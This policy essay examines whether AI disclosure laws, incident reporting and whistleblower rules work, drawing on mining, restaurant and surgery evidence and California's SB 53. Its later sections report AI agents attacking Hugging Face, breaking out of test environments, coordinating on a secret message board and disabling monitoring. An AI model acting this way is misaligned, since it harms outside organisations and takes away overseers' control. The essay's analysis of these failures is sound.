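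Another kind of disclosure tells people that they are dealing with AI. Bommasani and colleagues note that Utah requires chatbots to identify themselves as artificial in various settings, and the EU's AI Act has a similar rule. These notices are easy to understand and reach the people affected when they need the information, so they avoid most of the problems with long documents.

Public information is less useful when an organization uses AI to make a decision about someone. A job applicant who learns that software ranked her application still doesn't know which model it was, how often it makes mistakes about people like her, or whether a human would have chosen differently. She can act on the notice only if she has a right to receive an explanation, have a human review the decision or file a complaint. The employer also holds much of the information she needs, so a law that applies only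 to the model's developer won't give her access to it.

For most models, the public still can't find out:

- which websites and books supplied most of the training data
- whether a particular person's data was part of it
- how often the safeguards fail in everyday use
- which employers, insurers and public agencies use the model to make decisions about people
- how many jobs it has created, changed or eliminated.

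Developers could answer the first question from their own records, if they kept them, and could estimate the answer to the third by checking a sample of conversations. No developer can answer the last one alone, because AI companies, employers and government statisticians each hold part of the evidence.

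## Does disclosure make developers behave more responsibly?

A disclosure law could make AI safer even if no customer read a system card. A company that expects outsiders to see its test results may test more carefully, or fix a problem to avoid having to disclose it. Most of the good evidence on whether companies respond like this comes from mines, restaurants, factories and hospitals, where disclosure rules are much older than in AI.

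### Where the pressure could come from

Disclosure changes a company's conduct only if someone makes carelessness costly. The candidates are:

- Customers, who can switch, though they have little reason to pay for the protection of strangers.
- Investors and insurers, who can demand better terms from a company that looks likely to face lawsuits or a forced shutdown. Frontier developers need vast amounts of capital, so this could matter a lot, unless investors care more about which company gets ahead.
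- Staff, who can leave. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and they are among the few readers who can tell a good safety report from a bad one.
- Rivals, who can copy a good practice or tell customers about a competitor's bad record.
- Regulators, who can concentrate on the companies that look worst. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this helps an agency with limited enforcement resources.
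- Managers inside the company. To write a safety report, somebody has to collect results from several teams and an executive has to approve them, after which the executive can't easily claim ignorance.

All of these could plausibly affect frontier developers. Staff and managers may matter most, because their influence doesn't depend on the public understanding what is disclosed. But researchers have mostly studied customers and investors, since sales and share prices are much easier to observe than executives' concerns.

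### Mine safety: old information in a new place

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking. It requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to list their safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must announce it to investors within four business days.

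The rule is useful to researchers because it revealed almost nothing new. The federal mine inspectorate had posted its findings on its website since 2000, typically within 24 hours of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore test the effect of presenting the same facts to a different audience. It compared mines owned by 151 SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners weren't registered, before and after the rule.

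Relative to the other mines, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. The safety improvements meant miners produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Christensen and colleagues found little sign that public anger after the disaster affected large, well-known companies more than others, which it might have done even without the rule. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for a decade beforehand, and they reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that covered both and was also passed after fatal accidents.

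Investors' reactions seem to explain at least part of the improvement. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $41 million, or 41 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's frontier AI law. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual-fund ownership fell more than twice as much when the order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the inspectorate's website. Investors read SEC filings routinely, while few people visited the website and its data took some work to interpret.

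### Restaurants: a famous result in doubt

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection grade on a card in the window. Grading began in January 1998, although each city could decide whether to make the display compulsory.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B. This would give owners a reason to clean up, but also to pressure inspectors, so better scores alone couldn't prove that kitchens were cleaner. The most important finding was therefore that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell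 by 20% compared with the rest of California.

The study became the standard example of successful disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil, who described the action cycle, treated restaurant grades as a model for other policies. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since introduced grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, initially accepted the Los Angeles study's hospital result. They wanted to use hospital admissions to judge a grading scheme they had designed for Seattle, but admissions fluctuated too much to reliably detect even a 20% fall. That made them wonder how the Los Angeles study had detected an effect.

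The original study covered admissions from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data back to 1983 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. They also applied the original method to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading policies, and found the same "effect" there.

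They also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, and the model assumed that, outside Los Angeles, these followed the same trend as food poisoning, but one was rising while the other fell. Correcting this changes the estimated effect from a fall of about 24% to roughly zero when the rest of Southern California is the comparison.

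Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stand by their finding of a fall compared with California as a whole, but accept that it is insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles cards may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them, and a simpler explanation is that an outbreak was already fading.

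Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Customers probably do respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants compared with better ones. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get another. But without the hospital result, it's hard to tell how much the higher scores in Los Angeles reflected cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project mentions two findings from Ho's earlier research, grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York.

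The dispute suggests that the number of accidents in the first few years of an AI disclosure law may be a misleading measure of whether the law works. When accidents are rare and come in clusters, the count can be high or low whether or not the law is effective.

### Pollution: the companies report on themselves

The Toxics Release Inventory is the US government's public record of the chemicals that industrial sites release. It looks like a great success. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, reports that releases of the chemicals on the original list fell 42% from a 1988 baseline, a drop of nearly 1.5 billion pounds.

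However, the factories supply the figures themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from government pollution monitors. It found that when factories reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. Self-reported figures can also make a site look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it didn't exist.

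Even the real part of the fall may have had other causes. The Mackinac Center attributes the fall mostly to productivity gains and better technology, and there's no obvious comparison group of similar factories that the rule didn't cover.

A developer's transparency report is much more like this inventory than like a mine inspection. The developer designs the tests, runs them and writes up the results, so an improvement from one model to the next could mean that the model is safer or that the test is easier.

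### Surgery: choosing easier patients

New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how heart bypass patients fared at each hospital or with each surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied the report cards' effects on elderly patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme.

Under the report cards, patients and hospitals became better matched, but doctors and hospitals also became more selective about patients. Dranove and colleagues found that severely ill patients received fewer bypass operations and more treatments that were less effective but didn't count towards the report cards. Overall, treatment cost more and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards did more harm than good.

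An example with invented numbers shows how a published death rate can improve while more people die. A surgeon has 90 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 10 very ill ones, of whom 20% die. If she operates on all of them, she can expect 3.8 deaths, a rate of 3.8%. If she turns away the very ill patients, her published rate falls to 2%. But if 30% of very ill patients die without surgery, total expected deaths rise to 4.8, with 1.8 among the patients she treats and 3 among those she doesn't. Adjusting the rate for how ill her patients are would help only if the adjustment captured everything she can see for herself.

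Similarly, if the public judged AI models by how often they refused dangerous requests, a developer could improve its score by refusing anything that mentioned a virus or a security flaw. Doctors and security staff would lose a useful tool, while a determined attacker might get around the refusals by rewording the request.

### What worked in the mines

Mine-safety disclosure has the strongest evidence of the four, and its design differs from the weaker cases in ways that matter for AI. Government inspectors produced the information, so companies couldn't improve their record by reporting more favorably. Inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. A company also couldn't easily improve its record by turning away difficult work, as a surgeon could. The information appeared in a document that people with power over the company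 already read.

Restaurant grades share some of these features, which may be why customers responded to them. An inspector awards the grade, and the customer sees it at the door.

So far, frontier AI laws include little of this. California's law requires developers to publish summaries of tests they chose themselves, on a website that investors may never visit. A simple improvement would be to require listed companies such as Google and Meta to include safety incidents and outside test results in their SEC filings, which would probably take action by Congress or the SEC. Disclosure in filings might also achieve less than it did in mining, because a citation can lead to a fine or mine closure whose cost investors can estimate, but nobody knows what a worrying score on a biology test will cost a developer.

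### Could disclosure make a race more dangerous?

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that publishing frameworks and system cards would help the public and policymakers distinguish responsible developers from irresponsible ones. If responsible developers then win more customers, better staff or political goodwill, their rivals have to improve to keep up, which supporters call a race to the top.

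*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

In the model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 point if it succeeds, nothing if there's a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

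If two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, an expected gain of 0.005 points. But it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005 points. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team cuts safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

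If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the weaker team knows it is behind. It gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would give up almost all its precautions for a chance of winning. The leader can be certain of staying ahead only if its safety level is no greater than its lead. The average risk of disaster rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

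The average combines very different results for close and one-sided races. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and its rival's is 1.5. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk. If it can see that its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. But if the rival's capability is 0.4, the lead is 1.2, and a leader that knows this chooses complete safety, which reduces the risk from 20% to zero.

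Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster for a few other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't a realistic option because developers can measure their own models. The practical choice is between the last two columns. Making capabilities public can help when enmity is low and skipping precautions gives a large advantage, as in the third row. With five teams, doing so makes little difference because the race is already so dangerous.

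The model gives a reason for caution about disclosure, but it is not evidence of how AI companies behave. It assumes a single race with one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and several of them survive. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who are supposed to drive a race to the top.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the information concerns teams' capabilities, not their safety practices. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so if both teams raised their safety to 1, the same team would still win and the danger would disappear. Neither team will do this alone, because the other could then win by taking less care. But if each could check the other's precautions, they could agree to be careful together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements and note that secrecy about capabilities can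 make it harder to build the necessary trust.

This suggests that lawmakers should be more willing to make public what a developer does about safety than how far ahead of its competitors it is. Voluntary disclosures have tended to reveal more about a developer's lead than about its safety practices.

Publishing the capabilities of released models probably adds little to the race, since rivals can buy access and test the models themselves. Disclosures about unreleased models could add more. Ball and Kokotajlo propose that a company announce a major new capability when it first observes it. This would warn the public early, but it would also show rivals how close the race is while they could still react by cutting tests. Telling a government first would keep some of the benefit with less of the risk.

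### Have published frameworks changed what AI companies do?

Published frameworks have led other developers to publish their own. In July 2025 Anthropic listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies with policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy. This shows that developers will adopt a rival's format, but a company can do so without changing how it trains or releases a model.

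The most revealing test so far came from Anthropic, whose policy had included a commitment to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

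The new condition closely resembles the leader's position in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team that knows its rivals' capabilities can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had argued that a transparency law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. Anthropic kept publishing its own policy but changed the commitments in it. California's law, in force by then, also lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

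Publication still had some value. If the policy had been secret, Anthropic could have dropped the commitment without anyone outside knowing, and governments might have gone on assuming that a leading developer would stop if its safeguards fell short. But the policy change weakens the case for relying on public scrutiny to hold a company to its most expensive promise, because critics may move on within weeks while pressure from competitors continues.

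OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to interpret. The company's published framework may have helped, because staff had to compare Astra with a threshold that outsiders could read. But after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, any sensible company would have hesitated to release a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorization. We don't know what OpenAI would have done with a private framework, or none, so we can't give disclosure much of the credit.

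It is also too early to judge California's law by its results. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that in the year after the law passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. The models also became much more capable over the same period, so these incidents don't show that the law failed. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are often diffuse, indirect and difficult to measure.

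A convincing study would, like the mining research, compare companies that the law covers with similar companies that it doesn't. California's $500 million revenue threshold could separate the two groups. But there are only a few frontier developers, compared with 151 companies in the mining study, and the largest were publishing frameworks before the law required it. The most informative cases would be companies that had published very little, such as xAI.

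Researchers would also need a measure of conduct that the companies don't produce themselves. For example, an independent team could spend the same amount of time and money attacking each company's new models every six months and record how long the safeguards held. Counting the tests in system cards would be easier but would mostly measure how much a company had written.

### When it pays not to look

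A law that requires a company to disclose bad news, but not to look for it, can discourage the company from looking.

Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious danger. Finding the danger early would save the developer $15 million in later repairs and lost business. Without a disclosure duty, the expected benefit is 20% of $15 million, or $3 million, so the developer runs the test.

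Now suppose the law requires the company to publish the result, and bad news would cost it $12 million in lost sales and legal trouble. Discovering that the model is dangerous is now worth only $3 million to the company, so the expected benefit of testing is $600,000. That is less than the cost of the test, so the company doesn't run it. The law has made the public less safe, because there's now a one-in-five chance that the company unknowingly releases a dangerous model.

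Some companies reportedly avoid documenting their training data for fear of what they might find. Staff who expect a regulator or a court to read their reports may also stop writing down half-formed worries, although such notes are often how a company spots a problem early.

California's law partly has this problem. A large developer that carries out fewer assessments of internal use has less to report to the state. It would face a penalty if it skipped regular assessments that its framework promised, but it writes that framework itself.

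Lawmakers can change the calculation by making it expensive not to test. If the developer in the example had to state publicly that it hadn't run the test, and lost $2 million in business as a result, it would be better off testing, which would cost it $400,000 on average. This works only if customers or investors know which tests to expect, so a standard list of tests would help. The EU's AI Act directly requires developers to test models with systemic risk, though they can still choose easy tests.

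## How do failures inside a company become known?

A system card covers the tests a developer chose to run on a model it decided to release, but many failures happen elsewhere. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack came mainly from a research model the company used only internally. Because the model was unreleased, OpenAI wasn't required to publish a transparency report on it.

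Outsiders can learn about failures inside a company from employees who speak up or from incident reports filed by the company or a victim.

### Four choices in incident reporting

Bommasani and colleagues divide the design of an incident-reporting system into four choices:

- Which events people report. Narrow criteria miss surprises, while broad ones can bury serious cases under trivial ones. Bommasani and colleagues would begin with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it as the agency learns from the reports.
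- What information they give. A date and a short description cost little to supply, but an explanation of the cause may take weeks. The amount of detail can depend on how serious the incident is.
- Who reports. Most systems require companies to report and allow users or the public to do so. More reporters will notice more problems, but the agency then has to sort out the unreliable reports.
- Who receives the reports. They can go to an agency that punishes companies, an agency that doesn't, other developers or the public.

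Who receives a report strongly affects how candid it is. In American aviation, people can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration but doesn't regulate airlines or pilots. Bommasani and colleagues add that aviation reporting includes limited immunity from enforcement. A pilot who misheard an instruction and nearly hit another plane can therefore describe the mistake without much fear for her licence. Other pilots learn that the mistake happens without passengers finding out who made it.

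Reporting on cars and vaccines is more public. Drivers can report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and anyone can report a suspected reaction to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Outsiders can search reports from both, so a driver whose brakes fail can find out whether other owners have reported the same problem. But many of the reports are unverified, and a report that someone fell ill after a vaccination doesn't show that the vaccine was responsible.

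Publicity also gives a company a reason to find and report fewer incidents, just as a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. Suppose two AI developers each have 50 incidents a year. One monitors its agents closely and detects 40 incidents, while the other detects five. If the government published the number of detected incidents by company, the careful developer would look eight times as dangerous, and the easiest way to improve its record would be to monitor less.

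Making reports mandatory doesn't solve this. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting vaccine reactions is compulsory. They expect reporting to work best when companies and regulators both want to fix the problem, or when reporting brings some protection from penalties.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because other developers may have the same flaw and not know it. An agency can reduce this problem by sending them anonymized findings, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest. Existing public trackers can't replace these findings. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, scans news reports, so it misses incidents that nobody has made public.

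### California's reporting procedure

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on the Office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

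The 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define the word. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to settle on their own definition. A company might date the discovery from when an automatic alert went off, when an engineer read the alert, or when its lawyers agreed that the incident qualified, and these could be weeks apart.

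The public sees very little of this information. The Office can pass the confidential reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. There are no official figures yet because its first anonymized summary isn't due until January 2027. There are so few frontier developers that any useful description of an incident might identify the company, so the Office may publish little more than a total.

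SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, as aviation reporting does, but unlike aviation reporting it gives no immunity to those who report. A developer whose incident report reveals that it broke its own safety framework could still face a penalty for the violation. It could also face a penalty for failing to report, but only if the state found out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The public account of the Hugging Face attack took months to emerge:

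- 7 to 13 July: The events leading up to the attack, and the attack itself, took place. The attack lasted about two and a half days.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that someone had gained access to some of its internal datasets and service credentials, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how this happened. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.
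- 21 July: OpenAI announced its role. It didn't disclose what data the agents had reached or how long they had had access, as The Record pointed out.
- 27 July: Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction.
- 5 August: OpenAI revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.
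- 16 November: California sued OpenAI. The complaint disclosed that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an August report in which OpenAI disclosed that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The agents had also reached other organizations' systems.

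The outside investigators couldn't examine this whole history because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Within that period, the redactions seem to have done little harm. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions they explicitly mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

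METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests starting with narrower investigations so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

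SB 53 probably wouldn't have brought the attack to light any earlier. Even if the attack was a reportable incident, the 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it been in force, would have expired on 23 July, also after the public knew. The longer delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened, and a reporting deadline can't speed up disclosure of an incident that the company hasn't noticed.

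Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. These would include conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. I think this monitoring would help more than a shorter deadline, provided the law also required developers to report what they found.

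### One disclosure led to another

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that nobody detected these break-ins at the time. They argue that the public knows about the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the two companies chose to disclose them.

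This is clearly true of Anthropic. It is less true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A victim with a good security team can expose an incident without the developer's help, although it may not be able to identify the developer. (Hadfield later advised California on its proposals to strengthen SB 53, and the article supports a federal bill that would license independent verifiers.)

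Anthropic's discovery is a good argument for public disclosure. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report with California, Anthropic might not have known to check its records, and its three victims might still not know about the break-ins. An anonymized warning to other developers could have had the same effect, but SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to send one.

The public learned the total of more than 80 losses of control from California's lawsuit rather than the reporting system. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are cases OpenAI reported about itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says that every major AI lab has faced the same problem and that it has made "an extensive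 and transparent effort" to deal with it. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considered any of the 80 cases reportable under SB 53.

### The Australian government websites

California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The affected sites reportedly included a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, though these later dates are unconfirmed. If they are right, OpenAI warned the government about three months after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

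SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and neither case clearly fits any of them:

| Kind of incident | Attack on Hugging Face | Access to Australian websites |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No sign of harm on this scale | No sign of harm on this scale |
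| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries | Possible loss of control, but no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, since the agents used a secret message board | Unclear |

SB 53 probably didn't require a report in the Australian case. If it did, the 15 days would have run from whichever day in August OpenAI discovered the access, so a report on 10 September could have been on time or more than three weeks late. The report would have gone confidentially to a state office in Sacramento. SB 53 lists the bodies with which the state may share incident reports, and foreign governments aren't among them, so the report would not have helped an Australian patient worried about her records.

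A later discovery fits the law better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is close to SB 53's fourth kind of incident, but OpenAI could still argue that the agents hadn't deceived anyone, or that their behaviour didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes this judgement first and has an obvious interest in the answer.

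The state appears to agree that the current rules are too narrow. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published two days after the lawsuit, includes recommendations to expand incident reporting. It cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

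A better definition would cover any unauthorized access by a developer's model to another organization's systems, whether or not anyone is injured. Developers could report close calls confidentially, but they would have to promptly warn the victims of a break-in, wherever they are. Victims need this information to change passwords and check what the attacker took, so the usual case for confidentiality is much weaker when it means keeping a break-in secret from them.

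### Employees who speak up

An incident report depends on a company admitting that something went wrong. Employees may know about the failure before the company admits it, and some may disagree with a decision not to report it.

In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies, together with other AI researchers, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks.

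A non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticize a company, can silence the people best placed to warn others. Former employees no longer have to worry about being fired, but they may have most of their savings in the company's shares. OpenAI's exit documents had threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they broke such an agreement. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024 after they became public.

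SB 53 bans frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. The ban doesn't cover warnings to journalists or the public, so SB 53 doesn't stop a company from using a non-disparagement agreement to block such warnings.

The law gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her anyway. A court can block the punishment while the case continues and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

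Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must update the person who raised a concern each month on the investigation. Every quarter, they must also share the concerns with the company's officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

### Who is left out

SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that this excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address these risks. She also criticizes the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, an omission that would make it harder for employees to recover their losses from retaliation.

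Earlier drafts were broader. The version that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) analysed in July 2025 protected employees and contractors of large developers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

Suppose three people at Heron, the invented San Francisco company, notice that an AI agent has escaped from a test environment:

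- A risk evaluator reports it to the attorney general. SB 53 protects her if she reasonably believes either that Heron has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- An engineer on the product team isn't responsible for these risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects him if he reports illegal conduct, including a violation of SB 53. If the conduct is dangerous but legal, he may have no protection.
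- A contractor set up the test environment and knows exactly how the agent got out. SB 53's special protections don't cover her at all.

The contractor's position matters because a contractor's mistake led to the break-ins at Anthropic. The people who build and run test environments may be the first to know when something goes wrong, even if assessing catastrophic risk isn't part of their job.

### Dangerous but lawful

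Bommasani and colleagues observe that most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. An AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Their example is a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy.

SB 53 has mostly closed that gap for large developers by requiring them to follow their own frameworks, but the gap remains when a framework is weak. If Heron never promised to test whether its agents could escape, the engineer has no broken promise to report. The risk evaluator could still report the danger, but only if it met SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. SB 53 wouldn't protect either of them for reporting a lawful practice that could expose thousands of medical records without causing mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

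A law could instead protect anyone who reports a serious risk in good faith, an approach that Bommasani and colleagues suggest policymakers consider. Some employees would raise mistaken concerns, and companies would have to investigate them. That burden seems reasonable when the reports go to a regulator in confidence. Protection is harder to justify when an employee goes straight to the press, because she might reveal trade secrets or an unfixed security flaw.

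The EU's protections apply to more people. The AI Act builds on the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which covers contractors and former staff as well as current employees. The directive protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. People can also complain to a national market surveillance authority about violations of the AI Act.

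The Directive, like most such laws, covers breaches of the law rather than dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger from one of the most capable models may itself be a breach, which leaves a smaller gap than in California.

It isn't yet clear how often employees use California's protections. The attorney general's first annual summary of their reports is due in January 2027 and will be anonymized, like the summary of incidents. It will also leave out concerns that employees raised only through a company's internal channel, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to tell the state about those.

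## Does disclosure help hold developers responsible for harm?

Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal that something went wrong, but an injured person usually has to win a lawsuit or negotiate a settlement to be compensated. The developer holds most of the evidence she needs. Developers that expect to pay for harm have a financial reason to prevent it, so better evidence can also protect people who never go to court.

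### From injury to compensation

Holding a developer responsible takes five steps, each with its own information needs:

| Step | Information needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | That an injury or loss happened, and that AI may have played a part | The victim, her doctor or her employer; sometimes only the developer |
| Someone traces it to a system | Which model it was, what the user typed and what the model answered | The user and the developer |
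| A court judges the developer's conduct against a standard of care | What the developer knew, which precautions it could have taken and what other developers do | Mostly the developer; partly its competitors |
| The victim proves that a failure caused the harm | What would have happened if the developer had taken more care | Nobody for certain; conversation logs and experiments on the model help |
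| The developer provides a remedy | The size of the loss, and what change would prevent another one | The victim and the developer |

The patient whose hospital records were stolen may be unable to complete the second step. The hospital can tell her about the break-in, but the attacker's conversations with the model are on the developer's servers.

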